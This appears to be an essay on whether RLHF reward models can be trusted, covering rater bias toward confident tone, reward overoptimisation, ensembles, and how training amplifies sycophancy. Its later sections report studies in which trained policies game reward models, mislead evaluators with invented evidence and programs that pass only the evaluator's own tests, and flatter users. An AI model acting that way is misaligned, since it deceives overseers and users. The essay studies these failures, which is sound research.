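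Wright's general account, the information-dependence template, covers evidence that supports a claim only given some background information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boiling kettle shows that the liquid inside is at about 100°C only if you know that it is water and that the air pressure is normal for sea level. Transmission fails when the claim, perhaps together with other things you are justified in believing, entails part of the background information the evidence depends on. The evidence's support for the claim then can't pass to that part.

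The developer's reasoning fits the template. Her evidence is the 90% agreement, and her claim is that the model is right about 90% of the time. The evidence supports this claim only if she already has an independent reason to think the labels are mostly correct, so she can't get her first reason to think so by inferring it from the claim.

Wright also describes the presuppositions of a cognitive project, such as the reliability of its instruments. If you doubt a presupposition before you start, you should doubt the significance of any result. A developer who suspects that her raters judge by polish has this kind of doubt about a test that uses their labels as the answer key, and no score on that test can remove it.

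A high score can show that the raters weren't choosing at random. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that they track correctness, a 30% chance that they track polish and a 20% chance that they choose at random. If a high score is equally likely in the first two cases and impossible in the third, it raises the first two probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%, but the odds between them stay at five to three.

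High agreement between a model and its raters could even count against the raters. A model can easily detect polish but may be unable to check many of the facts that a careful rater looks up. If the model could match 90% of the labels from raters who judge by polish but only 75% of those from raters who judge by facts, 90% agreement with a given group of raters would suggest that they judge by polish.

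### Subtracting a known bias

If the developer knows how her raters are biased, she can try to remove the effect from the scores. A length or style control estimates how much a feature such as length adds to the score when other features stay the same, then subtracts that amount. In the earlier example, the fitted model had a weight of 0.27 for correctness and 1.12 for polish. Without the polish weight, it would rank every pair correctly.

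In that example, though, the model could always recognise the correct answer. Suppose it can do so in only half of the pairs. In the other half, polish is a crude guide to correctness, but the model has no better one. Once the correction removes it, the model will be right in 50% of those pairs, and its overall accuracy will fall from 80% to 75%. Ideally, the weight on polish would depend on how well the model can judge the content, but subtracting a fixed amount can't achieve this.

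It can also be difficult to measure how much to subtract. Revel and colleagues estimated an effect of eloquence by regression, but their rewriting experiment didn't clearly confirm it. A developer who subtracted the regression's figure might be correcting for a bias that the model doesn't have, and penalising whatever good quality tends to accompany eloquence. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favoured agreement with the user where the user was right, so a developer who penalised all agreement would be treating these good choices as bias.

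Both examples raise the question of what justifies the developer in calling a tendency a bias. The weight of 1.12 on polish might come entirely from raters' mistakes about which answer is correct, or the raters might know which answer is correct and prefer a confident tone, and the labels would be the same in either case.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the joint product of a person's preferences and her planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Someone who wants correct answers and always succeeds in picking them behaves exactly like someone who wants incorrect answers and always fails. More generally, any behaviour fits any preferences, given a suitable planner. They also show that choosing the simplest explanation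 doesn't rule out the silly ones, because some of those are about as simple as any that fit. One of them is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Separating preferences from mistakes therefore requires assumptions that observing more behaviour can't supply.

A developer can avoid this result for the question about summer. She wants the correct explanation whatever the raters want, so any weight they give to tone in its own right is an error for her purposes, even if it isn't for theirs. The result matters much more when she wants to know what people value, because she could then correct their choices only by using the values she is trying to learn from those choices.

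### Independent answers and better-informed raters

If the girl who looks like Jessica shows you a passport in Jessica's name, you do gain a reason to believe that she isn't Jocelyn. The inference is the same as before, but the new evidence doesn't depend on first ruling out Jocelyn. Similarly, a developer can test her model on questions whose answers she has checked herself. The test can support the claim that the model tracks correctness because the answer key doesn't come from the raters.

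Such a test needs plenty of conflict pairs. On a random sample in which one pair in five is a conflict pair, a model could score 80% while getting all of them wrong. She could take 40 questions and write a hesitant correct answer and a confident incorrect one for each. If the model scores the correct answer higher in only 12 of the 40 pairs, its estimated accuracy is 30%, give or take about 14 points, so it does worse than chance. If it does well, that addresses the worry about polish, at least for questions of this kind. She still has to extrapolate to questions she can't answer, which are often the ones she most needs the model for.

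The developer can check her raters against textbooks, even though textbooks are also testimony, because she needs only a source that doesn't make the same mistake as the raters. Astronomy textbooks contain errors, but their writers didn't arrive at the explanation of summer by choosing the more confident of two paragraphs, as the raters did. She doesn't have to show that testimony is reliable in general. Reductionists who require such evidence face the objection that to check what Alice says you may need to rely on Bill, and to check Bill you may need Carly.

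Giving raters better evidence addresses the problem earlier, by changing what their judgments are based on. A rater who can consult an encyclopedia entry on the seasons has less need to judge answers by their tone. The developer can also remove the misleading cue by having both answers rewritten in the same style before raters compare them.

A case from Graham, which Graham and Bachman include, suggests why the second method might work even if raters remain poor judges. Susan sees Judy knock over a statue in a library and tells Bill that Judy did it. Susan doesn't know this, because Judy's twin, Trudy, was close by and Susan would have mistaken her for Judy. But Bill could see Trudy when he heard the crash, so he can rule her out and learn from Susan that it was Judy. Similarly, a rater may be unable to tell an accurate answer from one that only sounds accurate, but a developer who has made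 the two answers sound alike can rule out that tone decided the rater's choice. Raters with nothing else to go by will then have to guess, which does less harm than an error they all share.

Raters also rely on beliefs about things that aren't in front of them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A rater who assumes that the trained car will drive perfectly should prefer the short route, but if the car drives imperfectly, her preference could send it over the edge. In the paper's study with human participants, priming people with different beliefs about the system's abilities significantly shifted their preferences.

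They also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting where labels contain no random errors. If a rater's estimate of an action's long-run value is off by δ in one situation, the trained system's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that determines how much later rewards count. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10. So telling raters what a system can and can't do may improve their labels, but telling them something false could make the labels worse.

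### Raters who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment with human feedback in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

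Earlier work by Lang and colleagues (2024) represents a rater's belief in such a case as a probability distribution over what might have happened. Suppose an evaluator sees a video and thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand has grasped the ball and a 20% chance that it is only in front of it. If she values a grasp at 10 and a near miss at 0, she will rate the video 8. But she would give the same rating if she valued both at 8, or a grasp at 7.5 and a near miss at 10. Even someone who knew her probabilities couldn't tell from this rating what she wants the robot to do. Her ratings of other videos, about which she has different beliefs, could show which of these values she holds.

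Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole sequences of events, so they describe beliefs in terms of features. The true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum, over its features, of how strongly each is present times how much the rater cares about it:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (value of feature)

feedback = Σ (strength the rater believes it has) × (value of feature)

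The values are the same in both sums. If the developer knows what the rater believed, she can use the feedback to work out the values and then apply them to what actually happened.

In one of their examples, a rater evaluates blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses a vulnerability in one valid block and doesn't think any other block has one, so her feedback can't show how she feels about vulnerabilities. A reward function that gives extra reward for them would fit all her feedback.

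Now add another valid block with the same vulnerability, which she notices this time. Suppose validity is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability −5, so she gives the first block 2 and the second −3. A developer who knows that she spotted only the second vulnerability can infer the value of −5 from the difference and conclude that the first block deserves −3 too. The rater was wrong about the first block, but her feedback let the developer correct her. Without the belief model, the developer would see two blocks with identical features and different scores. If the developer had learned from other blocks that validity is worth 2, the best compromise would be to score both blocks at −0.5, which would make a vulnerability worth −2.5, half of what it should be.

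In general, the developer can recover the true value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's actual features can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations the rater has at some point believed she saw. So a rater can be wrong about particular cases and the developer can still recover her values, as long as her beliefs are varied enough and the developer knows what they were. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the belief model provides the kind of assumption they showed to be necessary.

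In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features that a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that the developer's model of the rater can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the correct model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that large pretrained models could supply suitable features, but their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. A belief model can also be useless because it assumes too much. One whose only feature is "goodness" fits any feedback, but the developer would already have to know how good everything is to specify it.

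For the question about summer, the belief model would have to include the fact that most raters thought answer A was accurate. Their preference for A would then be evidence that they value accuracy, and the developer could use it to justify rewarding B. She could not draw that conclusion if they picked A because they enjoyed its confidence. The labels are the same in both cases, so to find out why the raters chose A, she would have to ask them whether they thought it was true, or see whether they still prefer it once they know that it isn't.

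## Does the warrant last when a language model is trained to score well?

When a developer tests her reward model on questions with known answers, she learns how reliable it is on the answers in the test. She then uses its scores to train a policy, which starts to write different answers. The reward model's accuracy may then change even though the model itself hasn't, because a method that works on one mix of answers can fail on another.

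### The same judges with different answers

Consider again the raters who share a taste for a confident tone. Each judges 30% of conflict pairs and 80% of other pairs correctly. One pair in five was a conflict pair when they labelled the data. Suppose training the policy raises this share to three in five.

| | 20% conflict pairs | 60% conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 70% | 50% |
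| Majority of five is right | 78.6% | 47.5% |
| Reward model fitted to their labels is right | 80% | 40% |

The raters judge each kind of pair just as well as before, but the ranking has reversed. Pooling their judgments strengthens whatever tendencies they share, which helps only while a confident tone usually accompanies the correct answer. The reward model does worse than a single rater once conflict pairs exceed 40%, and the majority of five does once they exceed about 51%.

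The policy has an incentive to produce such pairs. The fitted reward model gives a confident tone a weight of 1.12 and correctness a weight of 0.27, so making a hesitant answer sound sure raises its score about four times as much as making a wrong answer right. Changing the tone is also often easier. Even the small weight on correctness would favor the right answer if all the policy's answers sounded equally confident, but a correct explanation often needs qualifications that a false one can leave out.

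### Which answers should count?

A reliabilist has to decide which column of the table matters for the reward model's warrant. This is a form of the generality problem, the difficulty of saying which type of process produced a particular judgment. One could defend the first column by pointing out that a kitchen thermometer isn't defective just because it fails in a furnace. But the developer built her reward model to train a policy on its scores, so scoring answers from a partly trained policy is its normal use. The second column therefore seems the right one for deciding whether to trust a verdict on such an answer. The reward model's verdicts could then have warrant early in the policy's training and lose it later, even though the reward model itself hasn't changed.

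Graham's condition that a basis be safe, meaning that it could not easily have led to a mistake, has a similar result. In ordinary life, many errors that could easily happen never do. Training a policy makes them more likely to happen, because training searches for high-scoring answers, and the reward model scores some answers highly by mistake.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its top score to one answer in a thousand. That hardly matters to someone who reads a single answer chosen at random. But in best-of-n sampling, developers have a policy write n answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. With 16 answers, the chance that at least one has a mistaken top score is 1.6%. With 1,000 answers it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The reward model is still just as accurate on the average answer, but keeping the highest-scoring answer makes its mistakes more likely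 to be selected.

### Where the true score turns down

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reliable a reward model's scores remain as a language model is trained to raise them. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

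The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. To describe it, they measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy. This is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to write them than the old one. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

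best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains at first and β how quickly the gain erodes. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 1,400 answers, and the gain is gone by d = 5. The second formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000.

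Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

Random error in the scores can't explain the downturn by itself. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then an increase in quality, so more optimisation never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long.

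This experiment counts whatever the gold model prefers as true quality, so a gold model that preferred the wrong explanation of summer would be right by definition. The results therefore measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels when the answers change, not errors in that source. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

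### When people judge the trained policy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate a language model's output on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could test on cases of their own. They earned more for correct judgments in both tasks.

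The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs, but it makes the programming result less direct evidence about reward models.

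| What the policy trained on | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only the problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that errors on the same problems became harder to catch.

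The table also shows that the evaluators became less reliable because the answers had changed. They came from the same pool, didn't know which version of the policy they were judging, and spent at least as long on the trained one. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained version's outputs. In the first row, they did worse than chance on those outputs.

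The trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing as the reason for agreeing with a wrong argument. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

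An approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct after such training. Suppose evaluators approve 75% of correct answers both before and after. Based on the first row of the table, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 75/41, or 1.83, before training, but by only 75/65.1, or 1.15, after. If an answer has an even chance of being correct, an approval raises that chance to 65% before training and to 54% after.

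When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for actual correctness, its answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so training as such wasn't to blame. Haste by the original raters can't be the whole explanation either, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. The evaluators did have one, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with an hour. The experiment also used small policies, with 7 billion parameters, and covered only two kinds of task.

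### A signal from users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Among several changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

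A user's thumbs-up differs from the labels in most of the experiments on raters. A paid rater compares two answers, usually with instructions, while a user reacts, if at all, to one answer in her own conversation, and that answer may flatter her own beliefs. So the episode isn't good evidence that raters' labels produce sycophancy, and the company's account suggests that the older signal limited sycophancy. That account is an early assessment without figures, and it can't separate the effects of changes introduced together.

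Before the launch, the company's standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, because they liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because users had responded well. But if users favour agreeable answers, a policy trained partly on their approval should do well in a trial that measures their approval. Like the training signal, the trial did not distinguish agreeable answers from good ones, whereas the experts were judging on a different basis.

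### How training amplifies a preference

Why can a modest preference among raters become a strong tendency in a policy? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer this for an idealised form of training that maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

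(original probability) × e^(t × score)

where t is larger when the penalty is weaker, and so measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

In the summer example, 75% of raters preferred the wrong answer A, which gave it a lead of ln 3. Suppose the policy originally gave answer A 20% of the time and answer B otherwise. With t = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by three, and the policy gives it 43% of the time. This rises to 69% with t = 2 and to 87% with t = 3, which is more often than the raters chose it. But if the policy originally gave A only once in a thousand times, it would give A just 0.9% of the time at t = 2, because amplification requires a policy that was already inclined to give both answers.

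Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes any feature of answers, such as agreement with the user's mistake, more common exactly when that feature correlates positively with e^(t × score) among the original policy's answers. Here t is the strength of the training pressure. When the pressure is weak, training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

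The average score can be misleading when training is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are very persuasive falsehoods, score 4. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.4, so weak training reduces agreement. But at t = 1, the persuasive 10% raise the average of e^(t × score) to about 6.4 for agreeing answers, compared with 2.7 for corrections, so training more than doubles the odds of agreement.

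They also trace the difference in average scores to the labels. If a Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them to corrections is positive. That average can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average is about −0.11, and weak training will favour corrections.

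To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they then applied best-of-n sampling to ordinary answers, agreement with the mistake rose with n on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the rest. So optimising against the same reward model improved the answers to most prompts and worsened them on a large minority.

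They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the prompt's misconception. This would fit the GPT-4o episode, but they haven't tested the conjecture. They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the summer example, the penalty would subtract ln 3 from the score of answer A, and the policy would still give that answer 20% of the time. To apply such a penalty, the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief.

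### Keeping the policy close to where it started

One response is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, by penalising its KL divergence or stopping training early. Its answers then remain similar to those the raters judged, so the reward model's measured reliability remains relevant. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence.

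Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the limit should depend on the number of labels. In their simplified model, quality varies across answers according to a normal distribution, and the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, the labels no longer contain enough information to justify moving further. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only about ln 10, or 2.3, more units of divergence.

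They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains well, and far better than formulas in which gains grow in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, they couldn't statistically distinguish it from a formula in which gains grow in proportion to ln M. Under either formula, gains from additional labels diminish quickly.

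Limiting how far the policy moves helps less with errors the raters share. The reward model rewards those errors from the start, so the limit only reduces the damage. In the summer example, even t = 0.5 raises the policy's rate of wrong answers from 20% to 30%. The limit also reduces any improvement training would have made.

### Fresh labels

Developers can instead stop at intervals, ask raters to compare the policy's current answers, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds should add β × d × ln k to the gold score, if their coefficients stay constant and distances add up across rounds. The gain comes entirely from reducing the erosion that β describes, so losses from ordinary noise remain.

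Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model as the rater. The policy's gold score eventually fell below its starting point with one round, but stayed above it after four, even when the policy had moved far from its original state. The best method was to train each new reward model on all the labels so far and restart the policy from its original state, because policies that had already overoptimised were hard to recover. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

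Fresh labels work when the reward model has learned a shortcut that its raters don't use. In the earlier example, the raters checked every fact, and the reward model agreed with 90 of their 100 labels by favouring polish. If the policy exploits this until 60 pairs in 100 are conflict pairs, the same raters will still pick the correct answers, but the model will agree with only 40 of their new labels. Its loss will rise sharply, and retraining on the new labels will push it towards correctness, provided it can recognise correct answers. This reconnects the model's verdicts to the raters' judgments.

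Now suppose the raters themselves judge by tone, as in the table at the start of this section. Their new labels still favour the correct answer in 30% of conflict pairs and 80% of the others. The reward model's weights depend only on those two percentages, not on how many pairs there are of each kind. Retraining therefore produces the same reward model, with weights of 0.27 for correctness and 1.12 for polish.

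The developer might not notice the drop in accuracy, because agreement with the labels falls by only four points. When one pair in five was a conflict pair, this model matched 78% of individual labels and got 80% of pairs right. With three in five, it matches 74% of the fresh labels but gets only 40% of pairs right.

This calculation assumes that raters judge each kind of pair as well as they did before. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that they may do worse, in which case fresh labels could increase the weight on polish. Raters might also become suspicious after seeing many confident mistakes, but only if they find out that the answers were wrong. Experiments with gold models can't show which of these would happen, because they treat the gold model's judgments as correct by definition.

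### Several reward models at once

A developer can also train several reward models and optimise the policy against their average score, or against the lowest score that any of them gives. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for such ensembles. The idea is that an answer that exploits a flaw in one model will probably not get an inflated score from the others. If each of five models overrates one answer in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same answer once in 10^15. If they all make the same mistakes, all five still overrate one answer in a thousand, and a policy can find such an answer as easily as it could with a single model.

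Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially when the models differed in pretraining and not only in training on labels. But some faults survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparable failure when several language models evaluated mathematics solutions. Their combined score kept rising late in training while the share of correct solutions fell.

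Some developers treat disagreement within an ensemble of judges as a warning that a score is unreliable. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that disagreement gives no information about an error that every judge shares, the same limit Li and Cai proved for imperfect supervisors.
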